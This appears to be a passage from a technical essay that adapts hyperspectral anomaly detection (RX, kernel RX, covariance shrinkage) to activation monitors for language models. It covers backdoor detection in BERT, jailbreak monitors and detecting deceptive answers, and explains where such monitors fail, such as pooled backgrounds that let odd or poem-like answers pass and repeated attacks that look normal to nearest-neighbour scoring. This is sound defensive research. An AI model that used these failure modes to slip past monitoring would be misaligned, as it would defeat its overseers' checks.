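Fields and rivers have irregular shapes, so another approach divides the image into regions of similar pixels and runs RX separately in each. A common way to group the pixels is k-means clustering, which picks k centres, assigns each pixel to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. K-means ignores location, so it would put the lone desert tree in the same cluster as the forest, where it is not unusual.

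Theiler and Prasad therefore tested regions that follow the edges in an image. They simulated images of about a million pixels and moved 1,049 pixels to new places, so that each was normal for the image but not for its surroundings. In the more realistic of their two images, the variance within regions averaged 130, against 461 within square tiles. The regions also gave better detection at false-alarm rates above one in a thousand, but worse detection at lower rates, apparently because pixels near a region's border are less typical of it and cause false alarms. When they enlarged each region by two pixels and gave any pixel in an overlap its lowest score, detection at these lower rates improved dramatically, although the variance rose to 181.

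Pooling can hide anomalies in text too. Suppose a monitor reduces each activation to two numbers. Coding answers average (0, 0) and poems average (10, 0). Within each kind of text, the two numbers are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. If the operator pools equal amounts of code and poetry, the mean is (5, 0) and the variance of the first number is 26, of which 25 comes from the gap between the two averages.

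| Coding answer | Position | Score, pooled background | Score, coding background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | (0, 0) | 0.96 | 0 |
| Odd | (4, 0) | 0.04 | 16 |
| Resembles a poem | (10, 0) | 0.96 | 100 |

For two Gaussian dimensions, a threshold of 13.8 gives one false alarm in a thousand. At that threshold, the detector flags both unusual answers when it uses the coding background and neither when it uses the pooled background. The pooled background also makes the odd answer score as more normal than a typical one, because the odd answer lies close to the empty midpoint between code and poetry.

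The answer in the last row is like the tree in the desert. A monitor that compares each activation with every background and keeps the lowest score would give this answer a zero, because its activation exactly matches the average for poems. To catch it, the operator has to choose the background using something other than the activation, such as the user's request for code.

### Kernel RX

Kernel RX can follow a background of several separate clumps, or one with a curved shape, without anyone defining the groups. The idea is to map each point x to a point φ(x) in a space with many more dimensions and run RX there. The program never has to compute φ, because RX needs only dot products between mapped points, and a function called a kernel gives these directly. A popular choice is the Gaussian kernel:

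κ(r, s) = exp(−‖r − s‖² / 2σ²)

It equals 1 when two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that σ controls.

Theiler begins with a detector simpler than RX, the squared distance from φ(x) to the mean of the N mapped background points. Multiplying out the square gives

‖φ(x) − μ_φ‖² = constant − (2/N) Σₙ κ(x, xₙ)

so a point scores high when its average similarity to the background points is low. With σ = 1 in the code and poetry example, the average similarity is about 0.25 for a typical coding answer and 0.005 for the odd one. This detector would therefore notice the odd answer even with a pooled background and no labels. It would still pass the answer that resembles a poem.

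Kernel RX adds the covariance of the mapped points. This matrix may have no inverse, because N points vary in at most N − 1 directions and the new space can have far more. According to Theiler and Grosklos (2016), Cremers and colleagues proposed the kernel version and Kwon and Nasrabadi adopted it for hyperspectral images. Cremers and colleagues made the matrix invertible by adding a small constant λ along its diagonal. Kwon and Nasrabadi instead used a pseudoinverse, which ignores every direction in which the background does not vary. Theiler considers this risky, because an anomaly may differ from the background in those directions.

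With the constant λ, a standard matrix identity turns the score into something a program can compute:

score(x) = (1/λ) [κ(x, x) − kᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k]

K is the N-by-N table of similarities among the background points, and k lists the similarities between x and each of those points. All these similarities are adjusted so that the mapped background has a mean of zero. The subtracted term measures how much of x a combination of background points can reproduce. The size of K depends on the number of points, not the number of dimensions, which is convenient for activations. However, 900,000 pixels would need a table of 810 billion entries, so analysts use a sample.

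In an earlier test, Watson and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.78 with a sampled kernel RX. Global RX scored 0.62 on all 300 bands and 0.71 after they summed the bands in groups of three. But the kernel version detected fewer targets at false-alarm rates between one in 10,000 and one in ten, where an operator would probably work. They therefore chose global RX for the drone.

### A background that moves with the camera

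Many hyperspectral cameras record one line of pixels at a time as the aircraft moves, and the scene may change from forest to sand to sea during a flight. *ERX* updates the background after every line. It first uses a random projection to reduce each pixel to five numbers. It then computes the mean μ̂ and covariance K̂ of the new line and blends them into the running background:

μ_t = (1 − α)μ_{t−1} + αμ̂_t

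K_t = (1 − α)K_{t−1} + αK̂_t

A line's weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − α with each new line, so older lines lose influence faster when α is larger. With the default of 0.1, the weight halves in about seven lines. Each K̂ measures the spread around its own line's mean, so a gradual change from forest to sand shifts the background mean without increasing the estimated spread, whereas pooling the same lines would increase it.

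ERX's Australian developers tested it on images from a drone flight over a beach in Queensland, with tarpaulins, vehicles and cones as targets. The images had 3,072 lines and 108 bands, and were not corrected for the drone's wobble. The team also used a synthetic scene of 2,400 lines that changes between vegetation, sand and water, and a 13-band satellite image of wildfires in Sequoia National Park. On a small onboard computer, ERX processed 561 lines of the beach data per second, while the next-fastest method processed 62. The camera produces about 120 lines per second.

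ERX had the highest AUROC on the beach (0.941, against 0.805 for the best alternative) and on the synthetic scene (0.751 against 0.581). In the park, where the scenery hardly changes, it scored 0.959 and two older methods scored 0.992. The team then varied the memory length, and also ran each scene in reverse:

| α | Lines until a line's weight halves | Beach | Synthetic | Synthetic, reversed | Park |
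|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current line only | 0.933 | 0.725 | 0.700 | 0.977 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.937 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.989 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 0.956 | 0.735 | 0.788 | 0.979 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 0.845 | 0.551 | 0.267 | 0.959 |
| Equal weight for all past lines | Never | 0.922 | 0.720 | 0.623 | 0.990 |

The results at 0.001 are poor partly because the first line supplies the initial background and still has 37 per cent of the weight after 1,000 lines. Equal weighting has an even longer memory but did much better.

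The moving average also explains only part of ERX's lead. An older method that weights all past pixels equally and uses all the bands scored 0.805 on the beach data. ERX's projection and other changes raised this to 0.922 with equal weights, and the moving average added only another 0.019. When the beach data were processed in reverse, though, the moving average added 0.093. It seems to help mainly by making the result depend less on where the flight begins. With a short memory, however, a target that stays in view for many lines can become part of the background.

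### Layer, token and pooling

A language model produces an activation at every layer for every token, so the designer of a monitor has to choose which activations to use before computing a background.

In *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) compared all 12 layers of BERT, a small language model they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They planted six kinds of backdoor and scored each input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearer of the two class means. The best layer depended on the attack. When the attacker had altered the embedding of a single word, the AUROC was 0.999 at layer 1 and 0.786 at layer 12. When the trigger was a whole sentence, it was 0.500 at layer 1, 0.999 at layer 10 and 0.752 at layer 12.

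A defender does not know which attack to expect, so Chen and colleagues rescaled each layer's scores using clean examples and used the highest score. On film reviews, this missed an average of 0.5 per cent of triggered inputs while rejecting 6 per cent of clean ones. The best earlier defence missed 9.3 per cent at a similar rejection rate. These backdoors may be unusually easy to detect because they force a classifier to change its answer. Mahalanobis detectors did far worse on the backdoored and "quirky" language models described earlier.

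The same experiment supports the compromise from local RX. Chen and colleagues gave each class its own mean but used one covariance matrix for both, because they had few clean examples. Giving each class its own matrix made no significant difference.

An alternative is to use every layer at once. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) joins the activations from all layers into one long vector, measures the angle between this vector and the vector for each of 300 or 600 reference examples, called anchors, and trains a linear probe on the angles. The list of angles plays much the same role as the list of similarities k in kernel RX, although the paper does not make this comparison. Joining the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B gives 131,072 numbers, and the anchors reduce them to a few hundred.

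The anchored probe predicted whether a model's solution to a maths problem would be correct with an AUROC of 0.818, compared with 0.779 for an ordinary probe on one layer. For unsafe answers to a standard set of harmful prompts, the anchored probe scored 0.949 and the ordinary probe 0.965. Anchored probes on a single, carefully chosen layer did not consistently beat those that used all layers, so a designer with no reason to prefer one layer can use them all with little loss in performance.

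Which tokens to use depends on when the evidence should appear. Bakker and Louizos used activations at the last token of the prompt to predict an answer before the model gave it. They averaged activations over the response for unsafe answers and over the first 128 tokens for maths.

Averaging over tokens makes weak, persistent signals easier to detect but dilutes strong, brief ones. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens that vary independently. If every token is off by half a standard deviation, the average is off by 5 of its own standard deviations. If one token is off by 10 standard deviations and the rest are normal, the average is off by only 1. Taking the highest token score would easily catch the single token, but ordinary long answers would score higher than short ones because they contain more tokens.

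The variance of an average also depends on the number of tokens. Under the same assumption, an average over 20 tokens has 25 times the variance of an average over 500, so an ordinary 20-token answer would have about 25 times the normal score against a background of 500-token answers. Tokens in real answers are correlated, which would reduce the difference, but a monitor that averages should still compare answers of similar length.

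### What "nearby" could mean for a prompt

Image analysts sometimes define neighbours by spectral similarity instead of position. *Comparison of spectral and spatial windows for local anomaly detection* describes detectors that do this with windows in spectral space. A monitor could similarly use the most similar past activations as neighbours. The drawback, as in the code and poetry example, is that a coding answer that resembles a poem would get poems as its neighbours. If the log contains many examples of one attack, they would be one another's neighbours and so look normal.

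Task, language and length are safer ways to group prompts, because an operator can often determine them without using the activations. Grouping by user is harder to justify, because most users supply few examples and attacks would count as normal for a user who sends only attacks.

Dividing the background data into more groups leaves fewer examples in each. Four tasks, ten languages and three lengths make 120 groups. A million trusted examples, spread evenly, would give each group about 8,300, or about two per dimension in a layer with 4,096 dimensions. That is enough to estimate a mean well but far too few for a good covariance matrix. A reasonable design would therefore use 120 means and one shared covariance matrix, which is again the local-mean compromise.

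The reference data also have to resemble real use. When Bakker and Louizos took anchors from a curated set of harmful prompts and applied the probe to real conversations with a different model, the AUROC was 0.651. With the two datasets swapped, it was 0.796. The real conversations lay farther from their nearest anchors, which suggests that the curated prompts did not cover them well.

### When the model changes

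When a company updates its model, it changes the activations that its own monitor reads, whereas a landscape changes independently of the detector. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models to recognise harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then froze the probes and tested them again after up to 12 kinds of model update.

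Quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2 per cent of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, lowered it that much in 43 per cent of cases, or 54 per cent when Duan fine-tuned a model that was already quantized. Probes for personal information had large drops most often, in 57 per cent of all cases, and probes for refusal least often, in 8 per cent. In a smaller check, probes applied to the response lost more than those applied to the prompt (0.08 against 0.03).

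The updated activations usually still contained the information but represented it differently. New probes trained on them recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the frozen probe to the mapped activations. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, though by a lenient standard that counted a repair if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70.

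Duan did not test Mahalanobis detectors, but a calculation suggests that a frozen background would be fragile for them too. Suppose an update shifts the mean by 0.3 standard deviations in each of 4,096 whitened dimensions. Scores for ordinary answers would rise by an average of 369, about four times their usual standard deviation. A monitor set to a 1% false alarm rate would then flag more than 90% of ordinary answers.

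After a model update, the operator can run the trusted examples through the new model and recompute the mean and covariance matrix, which is simpler than the remedy for a probe. If the update had only applied an invertible linear transformation to the activations, recomputing them would restore the old scores exactly, because such transformations don't change the Mahalanobis distance. A moving average like ERX's suits gradual changes in what users ask, but after an update it would mix activations from two different models, so it is better to recompute from scratch.

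Replacing the model altogether is harder to handle, because a separately trained model has different internal directions. Anchors offer a partial solution, since any model can process the same reference examples. Bakker and Louizos trained anchored probes on some models and applied them unchanged to others. On average, the probes kept at least 85 per cent of their AUROC above chance. But the maths probe failed on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Its AUROC was 0.524, while a probe trained on that model's own activations reached about 0.785. An operator who moves a probe to a new model therefore still needs some labelled examples from that model to check whether the probe works.

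## Estimating the background in thousands of dimensions

The matched filter and the RX detector both need a mean and a covariance matrix estimated from the chosen background data. The covariance matrix is harder to estimate, and both detectors use its inverse, which can turn small errors in the matrix into large errors in the scores. In the design with 120 groups of trusted examples, each group had about two examples per dimension. With a separate covariance matrix estimated from each group, a matched filter would lose half of its signal-to-clutter ratio, and an RX detector with a carelessly chosen threshold would flag almost everything.

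### Too few points for an inverse

For N background points with mean x̄, the sample covariance matrix is

S = (1/(N − 1)) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ

Each term in the sum records variation along one line, from the mean to a single point. The N deviations add up to zero, so any one of them can be calculated from the others, and they span at most N − 1 independent directions. If N is no larger than the number of dimensions d, the sample has zero variance in at least one direction. S then has no inverse, and whitening would require dividing by zero.

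With one more point than dimensions, S usually has an inverse, but using it gives every point that went into S the same score. Three pixels in two bands each score exactly 4/3 unless they lie on one line, even if one is a thousand times farther from the other two than they are from each other. In d dimensions, each of d + 1 points scores d²/(d + 1), because the fitted ellipsoid passes through all of them. An RX detector that estimated its background from a patch of 201 pixels in 200 bands could not rank those pixels.

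### Why small variances come out too small

More points make ranking possible, but S is still distorted. The variances along the axes of the background cloud, such as 45 and 5 in the grassland example, are the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix. *SCOPE* (Chen, Nguyen and Xu, 2025) explains that a sample tends to overestimate the large eigenvalues and underestimate the small ones. For a direction fixed in advance, the sample variance is correct on average. But the smallest eigenvalue of S is the lowest sample variance in any direction, so it comes from a direction in which this sample happened to vary little. Similarly, the largest eigenvalue comes out too large because it comes from a direction in which the sample happened to vary a lot.

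The Marchenko-Pastur law gives the size of the effect when N and d are both large. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the sample eigenvalues spread between (1 − √(d/N))² and (1 + √(d/N))². They run from 0.09 to 2.91 with two points per dimension, from 0.47 to 1.73 with ten, and from 0.81 to 1.21 even with a hundred. The Mahalanobis score divides by these eigenvalues, so with two points per dimension it exaggerates ordinary variation in the worst direction nearly twelvefold.

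### What a matched filter loses

Radar engineers worked out the cost for a matched filter in the 1970s, because they needed to know how quickly an antenna array could adapt to changing noise. Reed, Mallett and Brennan (1974), in *Rapid Convergence Rate in Adaptive Arrays*, gave the classic result. (This is the same Irving Reed who later gave his name to the RX detector.) If the background is Gaussian with a known mean, a filter that uses S in place of the true covariance matrix keeps, on average, this share of the best possible signal-to-clutter ratio:

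(N − d + 2)/(N + 1)

Besson (2021), in *A short overview of adaptive multichannel filters SNR loss analysis*, derives the loss in signal-to-noise ratio by whitening the data with the true covariance matrix and rotating the axes so that the target lies along the first one. The ideal filter then uses only the first coordinate. In any finite sample, the other d − 1 coordinates have small accidental correlations with the first, so the estimated filter gives each of them some weight, even though they cannot predict the noise in the first. If t is the vector of these mistaken weights, the estimated filter keeps 1/(1 + tᵀt) of the ideal ratio. With two data points per dimension, tᵀt is about 1.

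The answer does not depend on the covariance matrix itself, so the same table serves for forests and for language models.

| Points per dimension | Points for d = 200 | Share kept | Points for d = 4,096 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1.0% | 4,096 | 0.05% |
| 2 | 400 | 50.4% | 8,192 | 50.0% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 80.1% | 20,480 | 80.0% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 90.1% | 40,960 | 90.0% |

The ratio is a squared quantity, so halving it moves a target from 5 standard deviations above the background to about 3.5. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the detection rate falls from 99.6 to about 89 per cent. That loss is tolerable for a matched filter, but it grows very quickly below two points per dimension.

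Engineers can make up for a shortage of data with assumptions. Besson notes that if they know the covariance matrix has a certain symmetry, as it does for some antenna arrays, they need only about half as many samples. No one has described such a symmetry in language-model activations, so a monitor needs other assumptions.

### Why old data look more ordinary than new data

The RX detector loses sensitivity too. In addition, S fits the random variation in the points used to compute it, so those points get lower anomaly scores than new background points do. A threshold chosen from their scores will therefore be too low for new data.

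For Gaussian data, the sizes of both effects follow from exact distributions. *Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality* (2019) gives the one for fitted points, a rescaled beta distribution. *Data-Adaptive Subset-Size Selection for Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimation* (2026) gives the one for new points, a rescaled F distribution whose average is

d(N + 1)(N − 1) / (N(N − d − 2))

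Putting in 4,096 dimensions and 8,192 background points gives these figures:

| Ordinary points | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Any, with the true mean and covariance | 4,096 | 91 |
| Those used to estimate the background | 4,096 | 64 |
| New ones | 8,196 | 256 |

Suppose the operator scores the background data and sets the threshold at about 4,244, so that 99 per cent of the scores are below it. The mean score of new ordinary answers exceeds that threshold by 15 times the standard deviation of their scores, so the monitor flags practically all of them. The false alarm rate falls slowly as the background data increase. With 100 points per dimension, or 409,600 in all, a threshold meant to give 1 per cent false alarms would still give about 3 per cent.

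The simplest precaution is to set the threshold on ordinary examples that were not used in the estimate. *Class Distillation with Mahalanobis Contrast* (2025), which applies the Mahalanobis distance to text classification, instead adds each new text to the background, recomputes the mean and covariance, and compares the score with the beta distribution. This comparison is valid because the new text, like the others, is then part of the estimate.

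Both methods correct the threshold, but neither recovers the lost sensitivity. A target 5 standard deviations from the background would raise the average score of new points by 50, which is 0.20 standard deviations of their scores. With a perfect covariance matrix, it would raise the average by 0.28 standard deviations. Recovering some of the lost sensitivity requires a better estimate of the covariance matrix.

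### Shrinkage

The most common remedy is to blend the sample covariance matrix with a simpler matrix T:

R = (1 − α)S + αT

The strength α lies between 0 and 1. One popular choice of T has the average variance in every diagonal position and zeros elsewhere. Another keeps each dimension's measured variance on the diagonal and sets the covariances to zero.

Suppose a small sample from the invented grassland gives the right variance in each band, 25, but a covariance of 24 instead of 20. Both choices of T are then the same matrix, with 25 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. At α = 0.1, the variances stay at 25 and the covariance drops to 21.6. The table shows how this affects pixel A, which is bright in both bands, and pixel B, which is bright in one and dark in the other.

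| Covariance matrix | Variance, long axis | Variance, short axis | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 45 | 5 | 1.1 | 10 |
| Sample | 49 | 1 | 1.0 | 50 |
| Shrunk, α = 0.1 | 46.6 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 14.7 |
| Shrunk, α = 1 | 25 | 25 | 2 | 2 |

The blend hardly changes the variance along the long axis but more than triples it along the short one, where the sample estimate had the largest proportional error. The blend also works when S has no inverse. If the sample covariance had been 25, the short axis would have had zero variance, and the same shrinkage would have raised it to 2.5. Complete shrinkage discards the covariance, so A and B become equally unusual.

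### Choosing the strength

Ledoit and Wolf published a widely used formula for α in 2004. It minimises the expected squared error, summed over the entries of the matrix, and needs no trial and error. A detector's performance, though, depends on errors in the inverse. Theiler, Cao and colleagues found in *Sparse matrix transform for hyperspectral image processing* (2011) that several estimators, including the plain sample covariance, were about equally close to the true matrix entry by entry, but their inverses differed greatly in quality. Minimising entry-by-entry error may therefore give too little weight to the small eigenvalues.

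Theiler, in *The incredible shrinking covariance estimator* (2012), instead chooses the α that best predicts data the estimate has not seen. For each candidate α, the program leaves out one point, estimates the covariance from the others, and computes how probable the missing point is under the result. It repeats this for every point and keeps the α with the highest average log probability. Done literally, this would require a new matrix inverse for every point. A shortcut that Hoffbeck and Landgrebe published in 1996 needs only one inverse per candidate, because leaving a point out changes its score from r to

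r / (1 − βr), where β = (1 − α)/(N − 1)

The same formula accounts for the gap between the scores of fitted and new points. With 8,192 points, 4,096 dimensions and no shrinkage, r averages about 4,096 and βr is about one half, so leaving a point out of the fit doubles its score to about 8,192.

Theiler's contribution was to replace the separate values of r with their average, so that the computing time no longer grows with the number of points once S is known. Theiler tested this on Gaussian data with the covariance of a real 224-band AVIRIS image. The approximation gave nearly the same strength as the exact calculation, and its bias was smaller than the variation between random samples.

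With T as the average variance, the best α was only a few ten-thousandths for 45 pixels and a few millionths for 5,600. This is probably because a few directions in such an image, especially brightness, have far more variance than the rest. They dominate the average, so even a ten-thousandth of it is large compared with the smallest eigenvalues. The same may be true of activations in which a few directions dominate, and an operator who copies a value such as 0.1 from another application could wipe out the structure that whitening is meant to use.

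Prediction is still an indirect measure of how well a detector works. *High-Dimensional Covariance Shrinkage for Signal Detection* (2021) derives a form of shrinkage that becomes optimal for matched-filter detection as the numbers of dimensions and samples grow. *Shrinkage estimators for covariance matrices in spectral remote sensing* (Theiler, 2024) compares the likelihood criterion with one based on detecting generic targets.

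### How much shrinkage helps in practice

*SCOPE* tested several estimators inside the RX detector on patches of five hyperspectral images. It deliberately used patches with about as many pixels as bands. Its own method lowers large eigenvalues and raises small ones by unequal amounts, chosen to guard against the worst case among distributions close to the sample. The table gives the AUROC for the version based on Kullback-Leibler divergence, one of three tested.

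| Estimate of the background | San Diego | Pavia | HYDICE | Texas Coast | SpecTIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample covariance | 0.772 | 0.887 | 0.998 | 0.889 | 0.962 |
| Ledoit-Wolf | 0.953 | 0.957 | 0.985 | 0.867 | 0.994 |
| SCOPE | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.998 | 0.910 | 0.994 |

Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage raised the AUROC substantially on San Diego and Pavia but lowered it on two other images. The details of the new method also matter, since another version of it reached only 0.780 on San Diego. These results show that the choice of estimator can matter a great deal, but they are a weak basis for ranking estimators because the images are small patches centred on known anomalies.

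Evidence from text is similar. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, studied chatbots that sort requests into known intents and should notice when a request fits none of them. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model with 768-dimensional activations, on five examples of each intent. They scored each request by its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest intent's mean.

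One of their experiments isolates the effect of the covariance estimate. They trained the model on 60 examples from the ROSTD dataset, five per intent, then computed the covariance matrix from either those 60 examples or about 30,000. The AUROC was 0.850 with 60 examples and 0.989 with 30,000, and most of the improvement came within the first 400. The model had learned from only 60 examples in both cases, so its activations already contained enough information to separate familiar requests from unfamiliar ones.

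A chatbot's developer would not have those extra examples, so Talur and colleagues next compared estimators that use only the training examples. When the sample covariance had no inverse, they used a pseudoinverse, as Kwon and Nasrabadi did for kernel RX.

| Dataset | Background points | Sample covariance | Variances only | Shrunk, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, merged into 3 intents | 15 | 0.714 | 0.948 | 0.949 |
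| SNIPS | 25 | 0.766 | 0.905 | 0.902 |
| ROSTD | 60 | 0.851 | 0.939 | 0.944 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.948 |
| CLINC150, 10 examples per intent | 1,500 | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.961 |

On ROSTD, shrinkage recovered about two thirds of what the 30,000 examples had added. On the version with three intents, it also cut false alarms from 66 to 16 per cent of ordinary requests, at a threshold that caught 95 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. Ledoit-Wolf's formula gave almost the same results as the fixed strength of 0.1.

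But ignoring the covariances entirely did nearly as well in every row, and slightly better on SNIPS. With so few points, most of the benefit seems to come from relying less on the sample's covariances, and the exact blend matters less. The sample covariance also did far better on CLINC150 than the formula of Reed and colleagues would suggest for 750 points in 768 dimensions. That formula assumes Gaussian data and one fixed target direction, while fine-tuning probably gathers each intent into a tight cluster that is easy to tell from other requests. The sample covariance may do worse on activations from a model that hasn't been fine-tuned for the task. Talur and colleagues call their estimators robust because they handle small samples, not because they resist targets hidden in the background.

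### Rotating pairs of bands

The sparse matrix transform, which Cao and Bouman introduced, makes a stronger assumption than shrinkage. It assumes that a limited number of rotations, each involving two axes, can describe how the bands vary together. The method finds the two bands with the highest squared correlation and rotates their axes until the correlation between them is zero. It repeats this step on the rotated data until it has made K rotations. Finally, it treats all remaining correlations as noise, sets them to zero, and undoes the rotations. In the grassland example, one 45-degree rotation is enough.

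With no rotations, the method keeps only the variances, and with a great many it returns to the sample covariance. Theiler and colleagues stop when the strongest remaining squared correlation falls below

1 − exp(−(ln N + 5 ln d)/N)

beyond which a further rotation would take more information to describe than it saves. For 224 bands, that means a correlation of about 0.52 with 100 pixels and 0.18 with 1,000. More data justify a more detailed model.

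They drew small samples from three real scenes: the Florida coast near Cape Canaveral, the National Mall in Washington, and a public test image of Cooke City, Montana. To judge anomaly detection without labelled anomalies, they measured the volume of the ellipsoid that encloses 99.9 per cent of the background. An anomaly is less likely to fall inside a smaller ellipsoid and be missed. Shrinking the sample covariance towards the matrix that the transform produces gave the best results on this test and on matched-filter detection. The advantage was greatest when there were fewer pixels than bands, and it disappeared when there were many pixels. Results for detecting changes between two images were mixed.

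The transform worked because the main directions of variation in a hyperspectral image tend to line up with its bands. When Theiler and colleagues rotated all the axes at random before estimating, as a control, the transform lost its advantage and simple shrinkage towards the average variance did better.

Activations may not have this property. Neighbouring bands measure similar wavelengths, but neighbouring coordinates of an activation vector have no comparable relation. An operator could repeat the control on a model by fitting the transform to its activations before and after a random rotation and comparing how well each fit predicts new examples. If the rotation makes no difference, the extra assumption is not improving the estimate.

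### Dropping dimensions, and the anomalies that go with them

Estimating fewer dimensions also reduces the amount of data needed. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the background varies most, and the rest can be discarded. With 10,000 trusted answers in 4,096 dimensions, a matched filter would keep 59 per cent of its signal-to-clutter ratio. With only 200 components, it would keep 98 per cent of the ratio available from the part of the target that lies in them.

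Reducing the data to 200 components would also discard everything outside them. The reduction therefore helps the matched filter only if those components hold more than 60 per cent of the target's squared length after whitening. The RX detector also benefits from having fewer directions to search, so it needs them to hold only more than about 17 per cent. A target in a random direction after whitening would have only 5 per cent of its squared length in those components. These figures assume Gaussian data, and they imply that the choice of directions matters more than their number.

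High variance is a doubtful reason to keep a direction. In the grassland example, reducing the two bands to one component would keep only the long axis. Pixel B deviates only along the short axis, so its score would drop from 10 to zero, the lowest possible score.

The pseudoinverse can have the same effect even when no one has decided to drop dimensions. Theiler and Grosklos (2016), in *Problematic projection to the in-sample subspace for a kernelized anomaly detector*, demonstrated this with kernel RX. They drew 50 background points from a one-dimensional bell curve and scored points increasingly far from its centre. The score rose at first, then fell. A very distant point has almost no similarity to any background point, so after the kernel mapping it lies almost entirely outside the space that the background spans. The pseudoinverse discards the part outside that space, and with it most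 of the evidence that the point is unusual. A wider kernel only moved the turning point outward. On the Cooke City image, with a background of 1,500 pixels, many of the most anomalous pixels no longer looked anomalous.

Their remedy was the small constant λ described earlier, which is a form of shrinkage. The score then has two parts:

score = (score within the span) + (squared distance from the span)/λ

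This detector performed well over a wide range of kernel widths.

Activations can have this problem even without a kernel. A thousand trusted answers span at most 999 of 4,096 dimensions. If a deviation points in a random direction, 76 per cent of its squared length lies outside that span, where a pseudoinverse cannot detect it. New ordinary answers will also lie partly outside the span, so λ has to match their usual spread there. If λ is much too small, the second part of the score will flag them all.

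Some evidence still favours dropping dimensions. In *ReMaD*, Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026) computed Mahalanobis distances using only the components that account for 95 or 99 per cent of the variance around the class means. They tested whether these distances could distinguish familiar kinds of image from unfamiliar ones in three CLIP models, which learn from images paired with captions. Their method had a better average than both the full Mahalanobis distance and the ordinary straight-line distance in 22 of 24 comparisons. One of the larger gains was from 0.856 to 0.905 AUROC, for the SigLIP2 model with ImageNet photographs as the background. ImageNet has over a million training images, so sampling error can hardly explain that gain, and the low-variance directions themselves seem to have been unhelpful.

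This may be consistent with the findings from remote sensing. An image of an unfamiliar subject may well differ from the background in the directions where the background varies most, while a faint gas or an unusual paint often stands out only in directions where natural materials hardly vary. We don't know which of these a deceptive answer resembles. Bolluyt and Comaniciu did not compare their method with shrinkage, which reduces the influence of low-variance directions without removing them. A cautious compromise would be to keep the squared distance from the retained components as a separate score.

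### What people have tried on language models

*TrajGuard* (2026) combines two of these remedies to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It monitors activations at eight layers while the model writes. At each layer, it reduces the activations to principal components, fits one Gaussian to benign examples and another to malicious ones, and shrinks both covariance matrices for numerical stability.

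*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reduces the data it needs by estimating a single covariance matrix for safe and unsafe prompts, with a separate mean for each group. It works on a guardrail model, a language model that screens prompts for another one, and flags a prompt that is far from both means as a possible new kind of attack. Sharing the covariance matrix helps when the groups have similar spreads, and it can be combined with shrinkage.

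No one appears to have tried the sparse matrix transform or Theiler's cross-validated strength on large language models. Cross-validation would be easier to adopt because it needs only trusted examples, and an ordinary computer can invert a matrix with 4,096 rows in a few seconds.

A better covariance estimate cannot fully fix a detector when unusual examples differ from ordinary ones mainly in high-variance directions, because whitening scales those directions down. This is why pixel A scores so much lower than pixel B even with the true covariance matrix, and more data would not change that. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) applies Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage to 77 features derived from a fine-tuned language model and examines a case where this happens. If deceptive answers differ from honest ones mainly in directions where ordinary answers vary widely, an operator would need labelled examples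 and a probe.

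## Correcting for backgrounds that are not Gaussian

A covariance matrix describes how widely a background spreads, but even a perfect one doesn't describe how often the background produces extreme values. An operator who takes a threshold from the chi-squared distribution assumes that extreme values are as rare as in a Gaussian. Real backgrounds usually have heavier tails, so the monitor raises far more false alarms than the operator planned for.

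### The same covariance with more extremes

A simple way to produce heavy tails is to multiply a Gaussian vector z by a random positive number α:

x = μ + αz

When α is large, the whole vector lands far from the mean. The contours of equal probability are still ellipses, as they are for a Gaussian, so these distributions are called elliptically contoured. The multivariate t distribution is a common example. Its parameter ν, the degrees of freedom, controls how much α varies. A small ν gives heavy tails, and the distribution approaches a Gaussian as ν grows.

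Theiler and Scovel (2009), in *Uncorrelated versus Independent Elliptically-Contoured Distributions for Anomalous Change Detection in Hyperspectral Imagery*, write the t distribution in a form that keeps the covariance matrix fixed while ν changes. In two dimensions, as in the grassland example, their formula implies that an ordinary pixel scores above h with probability

(1 + h/(ν − 2))^(−ν/2)

The table compares this with the Gaussian probability, e^(−h/2), for ν = 10.

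| Threshold | False alarms, Gaussian | False alarms, t with ν = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 50% | 45% |
| 4.6 | 10% | 10% |
| 9.2 | 1% | 2.2% |
| 13.8 | 0.1% | 0.66% |
| 27.6 | 0.0001% | 0.057% |

The distributions nearly agree for typical scores, so an operator who checked only typical scores would notice nothing wrong. But at a threshold meant to give one false alarm in a million, the t distribution gives about 570 times that many false alarms.

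The problem gets much worse in high dimensions, because the same α multiplies every coordinate, which multiplies the score by α². In 4,096 dimensions, Gaussian scores stay within a few per cent of 4,096, so even slight variation in α pushes many scores past the threshold. With ν = 100, any single coordinate would look almost perfectly Gaussian, yet a threshold meant for 1 per cent false alarms would flag about a third of ordinary activations.

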